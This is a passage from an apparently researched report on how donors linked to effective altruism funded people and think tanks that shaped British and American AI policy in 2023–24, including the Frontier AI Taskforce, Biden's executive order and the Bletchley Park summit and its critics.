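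Few governments or universities had paid anyone to test AI models. The network's donors had, through ARC, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety. In September Hogarth listed DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley as earlier employers of his new researchers. Open Philanthropy had funded the last three. Without that funding, the Taskforce could still have hired from DeepMind and Oxford, but it would have been much harder to recruit people who had tested models outside the companies that made them.

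Sunak released Ilott from his own office, and ministers let Hogarth make decisions quickly, as they had with the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce. Candidates could apply through a short online form.

Hogarth also cited the extinction statement when he appealed for researchers in June. Politico reported that someone shared the Taskforce's job advertisement on the Effective Altruism Forum, and that the movement's British newsletter announced Hogarth's appointment. At an effective altruism conference in London that month, Clifford urged anyone who cared about AI safety to join the government or arrange a secondment. He said there was "a huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides", but warned that hyping the apocalypse rarely worked with policymakers.

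Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was arranging to spend one day a week at the department before the summit. Chiara Gerosa, a civil servant supporting the Taskforce, helped teach a course on extreme risks from AI for policy professionals, which BlueDot Impact ran with money from a charity in the effective altruism movement. An anonymous AI safety researcher told Politico that effective altruists were "scrambling" to take part.

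In his second progress report, Hogarth thanked people in the San Francisco area who had privately urged their friends to join the Taskforce and used "their goodwill with company leaders" on its behalf. Nobody has published figures on how many recruits came through such contacts. Advertising where experts gather is sensible, and anyone could apply, but researchers outside these circles were less likely to get personal encouragement, which matters when a job pays badly.

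### The dispute over conflicts of interest

Hogarth had an obvious conflict of interest when he took the job, because he owned shares in companies whose products the Taskforce would examine. The UK government later published its arrangements with him. Four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He agreed to sell such holdings, and the government recorded that he had sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which later became a partner, although the rules did not require him to.

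The sale price was based on the shares' value on the day he became chair, so he could not profit from anything he did in the job. Anthropic's value has risen so much since then that selling probably cost him a great deal of money. The remaining worry is that someone who has backed an industry for nine years may keep its assumptions after selling its shares.

Journalists had less information about everyone else. The Citizens, a campaigning non-profit, investigated the Taskforce's advisers and researchers, and Byline Times published the findings. According to The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), Clifford's firm had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. Clifford had taken a sabbatical from the firm, but he was preparing a summit about companies like DeepMind while one of its founders owned part of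 his business.

Byline Times also noted that Google had given Mila $10 million since 2016, and that Krueger had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Christiano was a director of Ought, a research organisation that received $5 million from FTX's fund in 2022. The department did not reply when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he had left in 2021.

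A donation to a research institute gives its director little personal reason to favour Google, and Krueger's grants had paid for work on a danger he already believed in. Shares in OpenAI would matter more, because an adviser who held them would have a direct interest in how the government treated the company. The department did not say whether any adviser held such shares, though it could easily have done so. Hogarth had promised that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice, officials did not answer that either.

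Byline Times treated a belief in effective altruism as a further conflict of interest. It isn't one in the usual sense, because advisers who fear extinction don't make money if the government agrees with them. Jack Stilgoe, who worked on a publicly funded programme on responsible AI, had a better objection. He told Politico he worried about the Taskforce's lack of diversity and about a narrow range of interests capturing its agenda. Even honest researchers may all make the same mistake if they have learned about AI risk from the same colleagues and donors.

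A government spokesperson denied that effective altruism had influenced the government's AI policy, saying that ministers also wanted the benefits of AI, that they had consulted widely on the white paper, and that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". That may well be true of Clifford, though he had spoken at the movement's conference and told the audience that ARIA's new directors would share some of its priorities. The general denial is less convincing, because the Taskforce had just named six partners to help decide which dangers it should test for, and four of them had money from the network's donors. But the network's help with testing doesn't show that it determined the government's wider policy, and ministers still declined to regulate.

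The argument about Clifford returned three years later. He had stopped advising the prime minister in July 2025, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). In 2026 he accepted a job at Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair. The House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter published by UK Parliament, and he then gave up the chair. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* noted that nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

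### Early changes at the top

By the time of the third progress report, two of the researchers Hogarth had recruited in 2023 were leaving. Krueger's role had always been limited. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* described it as consultative when he joined, and his job was to help plan the research before the summit. After six months he returned to academic work and campaigning on AI safety.

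Chowdhury's departure was more surprising. She had organised an event at the DEF CON hacker conference where members of the public tried to make chatbots misbehave, and Hogarth had recruited her to help study how AI affects society. He announced her arrival on 30 October. Fourteen weeks later he reported that they had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue her other projects. There is no public evidence that they disagreed about priorities.

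Summerfield took over the institute's research on social effects, and Irving joined from DeepMind as another research director. In July a potential recruit had told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they would probably never hire someone like Irving. In a post for AISI, Irving wrote that he still considered direct technical research critically important, but wanted to inform governments about the risks and help society coordinate its response.

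These changes moved the leadership closer to the companies. The first recruits included people from three non-profits or university centres that the network had funded. By February 2024 the institute's senior researchers were Gal, Irving, Summerfield and Leung, and all but Gal had worked for or with the companies whose models they were testing.

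## Funded fellows and think tanks in Washington

The network's donors had been spending money in Washington for more than four years by the time Hogarth started recruiting in London. They couldn't rely on winning over one leader, because an American president needs Congress to pass laws and many agencies influence technology policy. They paid for a think tank and then for fellows, who worked in government offices and policy institutes. People from this circle helped draft part of the White House's 2023 executive order on AI.

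### A think tank at Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it expected more demands for government action as AI improved, and that it thought security officials cared too much about staying ahead technologically and too little about accidents and arms races. CSET would advise these officials and prepare its staff and students for "key roles within the policy community".

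In 2019, Open Philanthropy listed among the risks of its grant to CSET that the center could draw attention to AI and so bring about regulation that might be premature. Critics nevertheless later described the Washington grants as a campaign to license AI companies.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million. Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding fellows, to help with AI policy, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became known as an architect of the limits on advanced chip exports to China, which the administration first announced in October 2022. He told the newspaper that he had complied with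 every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support |
| Policy fellowship | January 2022 | $2.87 million | First group of fellows |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
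| RAND | May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |

Press totals differ from these figures, partly because reporters counted different grants. For example, Politico put the May gift to RAND at $10 million, while Open Philanthropy lists $14 million.

Open Philanthropy had committed about $105 million to CSET and the fellowship before ChatGPT's release. It made all three gifts to RAND, the defence research institute, afterwards, so they don't count as a prior tie. Matheny does count as one, having left the White House in June 2022 and become RAND's chief executive. Open Philanthropy let him decide how to spend the gifts.

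### The Horizon fellowship

The fellowship grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch the think tank, found that people who understood AI well often had no policy experience. It was usually easier to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had few programmes to recommend to the technical people, and that Open Philanthropy agreed to support one on a trial basis.

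Applications for Open Philanthropy's fellowship closed on 15 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Open Philanthropy offered most of the successful applicants eight weeks of part-time training, help finding a host, and pay for an initial six or twelve months. Those going to Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks. Their work in Congress could include preparing for hearings, building coalitions and "drafting legislation".

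Open Philanthropy names 15 fellows in the first group, which cost about $191,000 per person including training. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. One of the Senate fellows, Max Katz, joined the office of Martin Heinrich. In 2023 Heinrich became one of three senators helping Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, prepare AI legislation, so the network had placed a fellow in his office well before it became important.

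Zwetsloot turned the project into an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that by October 2023 all three of Schumer's chosen senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for two congressional committees and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in all.

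Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept salaries well below what AI companies paid because he wanted people who would later accept government pay. By 2026 the base salary for an ordinary fellow had risen to $130,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026).

Many fellows did work that had little to do with human extinction. Zwetsloot mentioned one who helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks, and others who studied technology infrastructure in Africa or how to audit AI tools for fairness.

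Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, though it also had other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The money became harder to trace after that. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which pass on gifts from donors they don't have to name.

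### The legal basis

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 seems to let non-profits pay fellows only in federal agencies, although Politico wrote that it also covers fellows in Congress. The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) describes agreements under the act that place someone from an outside institution in a federal agency. Fellows in Congress come under Congress's own ethics rules, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, has warned that sponsors could misuse congressional fellowships if Congress doesn't enforce those rules.

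Donors don't necessarily pay for an agency placement either. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he worked at the White House, and the government reimbursed the university every month. The network was using a legal and common arrangement. Ho, Martin and O'Connell (2024), legal scholars at Stanford, call it "governing by assignment" and describe agencies using it to make up for a severe shortage of experts.

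### Politico's charges and the replies

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon drew public attention to the fellowship with the first of several Politico articles on the subject. Tim Stretton of POGO told him that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders had an interest, and objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from.

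Zwetsloot answered that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, choose offices for its fellows or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said his organisation had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the start. Both pointed out that other bodies, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also funded fellows in Congress. Google and Microsoft were also helping to pay for congressional staff who worked on AI.

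The early documents only partly support these replies. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. In the 2021 call for applications, Open Philanthropy itself offered to introduce fellows to hiring managers, and extensions required its agreement. Zwetsloot's team may well have done all the work in Open Philanthropy's name, but applicants would have had trouble telling the two apart. The programme probably didn't require belief in existential risk, though people who already took it seriously were the most likely to apply.

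In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico feature from the winter of 2023–24, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former effective altruist, called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". This was plausible for people who worked only on AI policy. But Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022 alone, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). The first fellowship grant was about 4% of that. The comparison somewhat understates the network's relative spending on AI, because the companies also lobbied on taxes, privacy and many other issues, and CSET's grants were far larger than the fellowship grant. Still, Open Philanthropy's money stood out mainly because so few others were paying people to think about AI in particular.

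A subtler charge was that the money changed what researchers chose to study. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Politico that her superiors had pressed staff to present problems as catastrophic to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that it did not work on existential risk. Several other critics insisted on anonymity because they depended on the same funders. Their fear of losing grants is some evidence of the funders' power, although their anonymity prevents readers from judging their claims.

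### The argument about licensing

The most serious policy disagreement was over licences for companies that build advanced AI. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group founded by the creator of eBay. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the draft was not yet final. Alstott's critics saw the plan only because somebody passed on the email, whereas Ord had published his plan for Britain in parliamentary evidence, where anyone could object to it.

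Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would strengthen the monopolies of the few companies that could cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and favour smaller firms, which build less dangerous systems and wouldn't need a licence.

They were partly talking about different firms. A start-up that stays below the threshold avoids the cost, as Levine said, but one that wants to compete with OpenAI must pay it and can afford it less easily than OpenAI can. Altman had asked Congress for licences, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed them in June because the idea "looks like picking winners". Even if the network was working on behalf of the companies it had funded, those companies did not agree on licensing.

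Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. Critics had another reason to suspect him because he had just joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body with power over some seats on Anthropic's board. RAND said he had no financial interest in Anthropic and that RAND did not let funders influence its conclusions.

### Who wrote the executive order

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff to President Biden in charge of the order, came to AI by another route, having spent years worrying about what social media did to children and helped negotiate California's privacy law. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile published that week, describes a meeting he held in the spring of 2023 with Tristan Harris and colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit Reed had helped set up in 2018. They warned him that new AI tools could find holes in computer code and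 mimic a voice from three seconds of speech. Voice cloning particularly worried Reed, who said the White House was concerned about home-made biological weapons but "just as worried about what scammers can do".

Reed chaired meetings on AI three times a week with the president's senior advisers on economics, national security and science. In May, the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and gave them a month to suggest rules for their industry. This led to the voluntary commitments of July, which included outside testing before release.

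Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. One of its eight main parts dealt with safety and security. The others covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international cooperation.

Section 4, on safety, contained the rule most closely linked to the network. Companies had to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need nearly four months at full speed to do this. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in safety tests, though it did not have to pass them. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

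*DC vs. Silicon Valley* lists the policies that effective altruists and their allies were promoting in Washington. The order adopted some of them.

| Policy they promoted | What the order did |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting rules for advanced models | Required reports above 10²⁶ operations |
| Controls on combining AI with biotechnology | Set the lower threshold for biological models, and made federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders |
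| Restrictions on open-source models | Asked officials to consult and report |
| Licences for AI companies | Nothing |
| A pause in training giant models | Nothing |

RAND's contact with the White House is much better documented than any contact behind Britain's 2021 strategy. Matheny told a meeting inside RAND in October that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. Senator Ted Cruz quoted the report in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). A RAND spokesman described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), he defended it as part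 of RAND's ordinary work of doing research and sharing the results.

Cruz added that the order adopted all six recommendations that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September, but he didn't list them. Cruz was not neutral. In his letter, he treated the order as a plan to censor Americans and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. But his central claim about the drafting came from Politico, and RAND acknowledged making some contribution.

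The case that the network influenced the reporting rule is strong. Matheny's tie predates ChatGPT, RAND supplied text, and the rule resembles ideas about monitoring computing power that CLTR and others had been proposing to the British government since 2022. The case is weaker for safety testing, because the companies had already promised it in July and an order on AI would probably have mentioned it anyway. National security officials also had their own reasons to want to know who was training the largest models. The biological rules matched a subject on which the network had spent heavily. Alstott had testified about it a few weeks earlier, and Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

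Other parts of the order came from people with different concerns. In October 2022 the White House had published a 73-page Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, written under the sociologist Alondra Nelson with guidance from Reed. It dealt with problems such as algorithms that unfairly refuse people credit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote it, became a leading critic of Open Philanthropy's influence and called the group's fears "speculative science fiction". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, spent the summer of 2023 working with allies to keep the White House focused on biased algorithms. When the order came out, she was "thrilled" that it directed the housing secretary to look into AI systems that screen tenants.

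The two camps overlapped slightly. Open Philanthropy had funded one of the first 15 fellows at Givens's organisation. But an order written only by people who feared extinction would have been much shorter, and nobody in the network needed to argue for the housing provision.

RAND's role in the order worried some of its own staff. Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) described a wave of concern inside RAND about its links with effective altruism.

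### Paul Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

The order gave much of the work on testing standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency in the Commerce Department. On 1 November, in a speech at the US embassy in London, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that NIST would house a US AI Safety Institute. Like its British counterpart, the institute would help the government evaluate AI systems. The order did not mention an institute by name, although people often say the order created it, as Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) does.

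In April 2024 the Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the new institute. Few people knew more about the institute's main task. He had invented one of the main techniques for training chatbots to behave as people want, and founded the non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

His critics objected mostly to his beliefs. The Daily Beast quoted a post that gave his estimate of the chance of doom as 50% once AI systems reached human-level intelligence, and described his appointment as part of a wider movement of "AI doomers" into government. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) described a draft bill that would have let officials seize model weights or halt frontier AI in an emergency. It claimed that groups funded by Open Philanthropy were trying to impose the same powers without Congress,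 through a "pipeline" of officials such as Christiano.

Neither he nor the institute could stop anybody from training a model. He could write guidance, and run tests if companies agreed to them. His estimate of the danger would be a poor reason to exclude him, since an agency that tests for catastrophic risks will attract people who believe in them. Conflicts of interest were a fairer objection, because he was to examine models from OpenAI, where he had worked, and Anthropic, whose chief executive was his former housemate.

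### Washington and London compared

Britain's network worked through a few people close to the prime minister, and it moved quickly once Sunak was interested. Ministers changed the Taskforce's purpose within eight weeks. There were many more American fellows, and most were junior. A fellow might prepare a senator's questions or draft part of a bill, but Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI. A bill also had to pass both chambers. Licensing, which Blumenthal proposed and several of the network's experts supported, did not become law.

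The fellows attracted journalists' attention, but no published account of the executive order's drafting gives them an important role. The network's clearest success came through Matheny, who had been a senior White House official, and Alstott, who had worked there with him. CSET had helped by giving Matheny a base before he joined the administration. A few experienced people with the right contacts mattered most, as in London, despite the difference in numbers.

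This approach was also expensive. Open Philanthropy committed roughly five times as much to CSET and the first fellows as it granted to FHI in 2017 and 2018. In return, it got a network of contacts that didn't depend on one politician or party. By 2025 Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic offices in Congress, and some stayed on as permanent staff.

These contacts did not produce a law. In April 2024, a RAND paper on AI and misinformation warned that President Biden's executive order on AI "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress had not passed any such law by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order.

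## Who was missing: civil society at the Bletchley summit and the wider public

Britain's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park two days after President Biden signed his executive order. Researchers who had worried about extreme risks for years discussed them with ministers from around the world, including China. That same week, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained to Sunak that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They included trade unions with tens of millions of members, while the elite network had no such membership.

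### The guest list

The official guest list in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 120 organisations and governments, not counting the UK government. It places 46 of them under "Academia and civil society", a broad heading that includes Oxford University, Open Philanthropy and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The first four rows of this table divide those 46 by type of organisation.

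| Type | Number | Who they were |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities, academies and research institutes | 25 | Including Oxford, Stanford, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| The network | 7 | Alignment Research Center, Center for AI Safety, CLTR, GovAI, Collective Intelligence Project, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| Groups concerned mainly with rights and present harms | 7 | Ada Lovelace Institute, African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Center for Democracy & Technology, Mozilla Foundation, RealML |
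| Other research and policy bodies | 7 | ARIA, Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Cohere for AI, Concordia AI, Partnership on AI, RAND |
| Companies and related organisations | 40 | Including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Tencent and the trade body techUK |
| Foreign governments | 27 | Including the United States, China, India, Kenya and Brazil |
| International organisations | 7 | Including the United Nations, the OECD and the European Commission |

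Some of these organisations could go in a different row. RAND would bring the network's total to eight if Jason Matheny's ties counted for the whole institute. Apollo Research and Conjecture are listed as companies, though both worked on AI safety. The universities employed people on both sides of the argument. Berkeley, for example, had both Stuart Russell, who had warned about extinction for years, and Deborah Raji, who had criticised the network's plan for licences.

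The network and its critics had the same number of places, which suggests the government did not invite only people worried about extinction. But almost all the critics on the list were research institutes and advocacy groups, much like the network's own organisations. The list included no trade union or consumer organisation, although techUK was there for the technology industry.

The government cited a lack of space. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, wrote in early October that there would be about 100 attendees and that this meant "very tough decisions", as UKTN (2023) reported. He said the only companies present would be those building the most powerful models, so that they would face proper scrutiny.

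The final list was looser than that and included Sony, Salesforce, Palantir and the cyber security firm Darktrace, none of them an obvious rival to OpenAI. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). About 150 people attended the summit. The government may have had good reasons to hear from companies that use AI or sell chips, but if it had room for them, it could also have invited the Trades Union Congress (TUC).

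### Why the agenda stopped at frontier AI

In its introduction to the summit, the UK Government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harms of any kind, including psychological and economic ones. But it focused the summit on misuse, such as a terrorist getting help from AI with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to hold human values. It argued that both risks were most likely to come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

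The British government acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate against people and automate many jobs, but thought other forums should handle these problems. The G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI were already working on them, and Britain had its own white paper on AI regulation.

Leaving bias and job losses to other forums was a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. The summit included them in a discussion they would otherwise have missed. But because Kenya and Nigeria were outside those groups, they had no seat in most of the forums that were supposed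 to deal with bias and job losses.

MPs challenged the domestic half of the argument a week later, when Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Greg Clark, the committee's chairman, asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian didn't know, and said the department was considering the question as part of its response to the white paper. Clark also raised the government's standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms. It was voluntary, the white paper had not mentioned it, and by his count it had produced only six reports since 2022.

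Mian answered that existing regulators were coping. The Information Commissioner had already taken enforcement action over AI, and Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act. The department had seen no evidence that any regulator lacked the powers it needed. Clark thought it would be a "bizarre remarkable coincidence" if regulators set up before the latest AI all turned out to have exactly the right powers. Clark had the stronger argument, because a summit can leave present harms to other bodies only if those bodies are dealing with them, and the department had not yet checked.

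The discussions at Bletchley were somewhat broader than planned. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired one of the first day's eight roundtables, which dealt with AI's effects on society. Clifford told MPs that researchers from the new AI Safety Institute had demonstrated a model that gave less ambitious advice when given clues that the person asking was working class.

### What the countries agreed

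Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the summit's first day. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not, and named cyber security and biotechnology as special concerns. They also affirmed the need to address fairness, privacy, bias and human rights. New Zealand, which was on the guest list, joined the declaration a year later.

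Their promises were modest. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies based on it, which could differ by country. They would support an international research network on frontier AI safety and meet again in 2024. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure and control dangerous capabilities, but let the companies decide how much openness was appropriate.

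Clifford told MPs that the Declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations. The words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear in it, although Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in full a few days before. It does use the network's language of "alignment with human intent", which China and the United States both accepted. Two years earlier, a British strategy paper had given a similar idea one sentence.

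On the second day a smaller group agreed on safety tests. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies. The companies said they would let governments test their next models for national security risks before release. Clifford told MPs this was necessary for two reasons. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and commercial pressure would make it hard to wait that long again. Private companies also didn't know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. Clifford said the plan from the start was to leave China out of this agreement, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. He also admitted that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

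Some guests wanted much more than this. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several thought governments would eventually have to turn the voluntary commitments into law. Someone suggested treating a model as dangerous until its developer proved otherwise. The roundtable on loss of control did not think current models posed an existential risk but could not rule it out for future ones, according to the first day's notes in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It also raised a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development, seven months after the pause letter. The ministers put these ideas off to later summits in South Korea and France.

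They also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The report would make no policy recommendations.

### The open letter and the fringe

The letter to Sunak came out on 30 October, two days before the summit. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) names its three organisers: the TUC, which brings together 48 unions with 5.5 million members; the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI. The signatories included the main American and European union federations, Amnesty International, Liberty and Consumers International.

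They called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote existential risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people. An algorithm might fire someone, or a lender might turn them down because of their postcode. Police forces were using discredited software to predict crime, and artists and small businesses were losing out to a few large companies. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had yet to get a seat at the table.

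The AI Now Institute and Mozilla signed the letter although both were on the guest list, so at least some signatories were not objecting simply because they hadn't been invited. They argued that tackling today's problems would lay the foundations for managing later ones. But the letter had the same weakness as the extinction statement, because the signatories did not tell Sunak which law to pass. They asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", which is a demand about who decides.

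By Frank's account, most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit met at the British Library instead. The library was the main venue of the AI Fringe, a series of talks and panels held independently of the government from 30 October to 3 November, according to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023). In a report published afterwards, the AI Fringe organisers said they wanted to give a platform to all communities, including those often ignored. The subjects included democracy, bias and the future of work.

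Insiders helped to organise the London fringe, though. The law firm Clifford Chance was one organiser, and the firm's *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023) names Google DeepMind, the AI company Faculty and the consultancy Milltown Partners among the others. Google DeepMind and Faculty also had places at Bletchley. Companies could speak at both events, while most unions and campaigners could speak only at the one in London.

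The UK Government held 24 events with hundreds of participants before the summit, according to its own summary. These included discussions at the Royal Society and the British Academy. Participants raised bias, job losses and the danger that complicated rules would favour the largest companies. Officials published these views without saying how many people held each one, and did not try to find out whether participants agreed. The government said the conversations had shaped the summit, but it had published the summit's five objectives before the four main meetings.

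### Clifford's defence

On 8 November, two days before Clifford's appointment ended, MPs asked him and Mian about the complaints. Mian thought the press had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups worried about the present and technical experts worried about extinction. He correctly noted that the published guest list included organisations interested in both. This responded to a complaint about which views the government had heard, but the TUC had complained about whom the guests represented.

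Clifford rejected the contrast between short-term and long-term risks because he expected companies to release models as soon as 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4. He told Clark that biased systems were a safety risk too. Later in the session he admitted that governments still disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues, and he expected "fierce international debate" about it.

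He also denied that the summit was a case of regulatory capture. Companies that built unusually powerful models would face unusual scrutiny, he said, while small businesses could get on with using them. This is a good reply to people who fear that large companies will use regulation to crush their rivals. But the open letter expressed a different fear, that the companies had influenced what governments chose to talk about, and Clifford's reply doesn't address it. He had also just explained that the companies were free to walk away from the scrutiny.

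### Two arguments about safety

People on both sides used the word "existential" that week but disagreed about what it meant. Vice-President Kamala Harris, speaking at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, described an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. Schaake's roundtable described AI as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The network used the word narrowly, and its whole case for putting AI ahead of other causes depended on that narrow meaning. An algorithm that cuts off one man's insurance can ruin his life, but a government can find the mistake and compensate him, which would be impossible after an extinction.

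The critics doubted that this justified so much attention. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, warned that if governments defined AI safety mainly by extreme risks, every system already in use would fall outside international rules. A prime minister who worries about superintelligence can still use a crude fraud detector to decide whether poor people get their benefits. Amnesty International's Damini Satija pointed out in *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters".

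Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made a more unusual argument. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled that governments had warned, in good faith, of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came. They paid too little attention to ordinary software flaws, which let criminals and foreign states steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that governments would repeat the pattern with AI.

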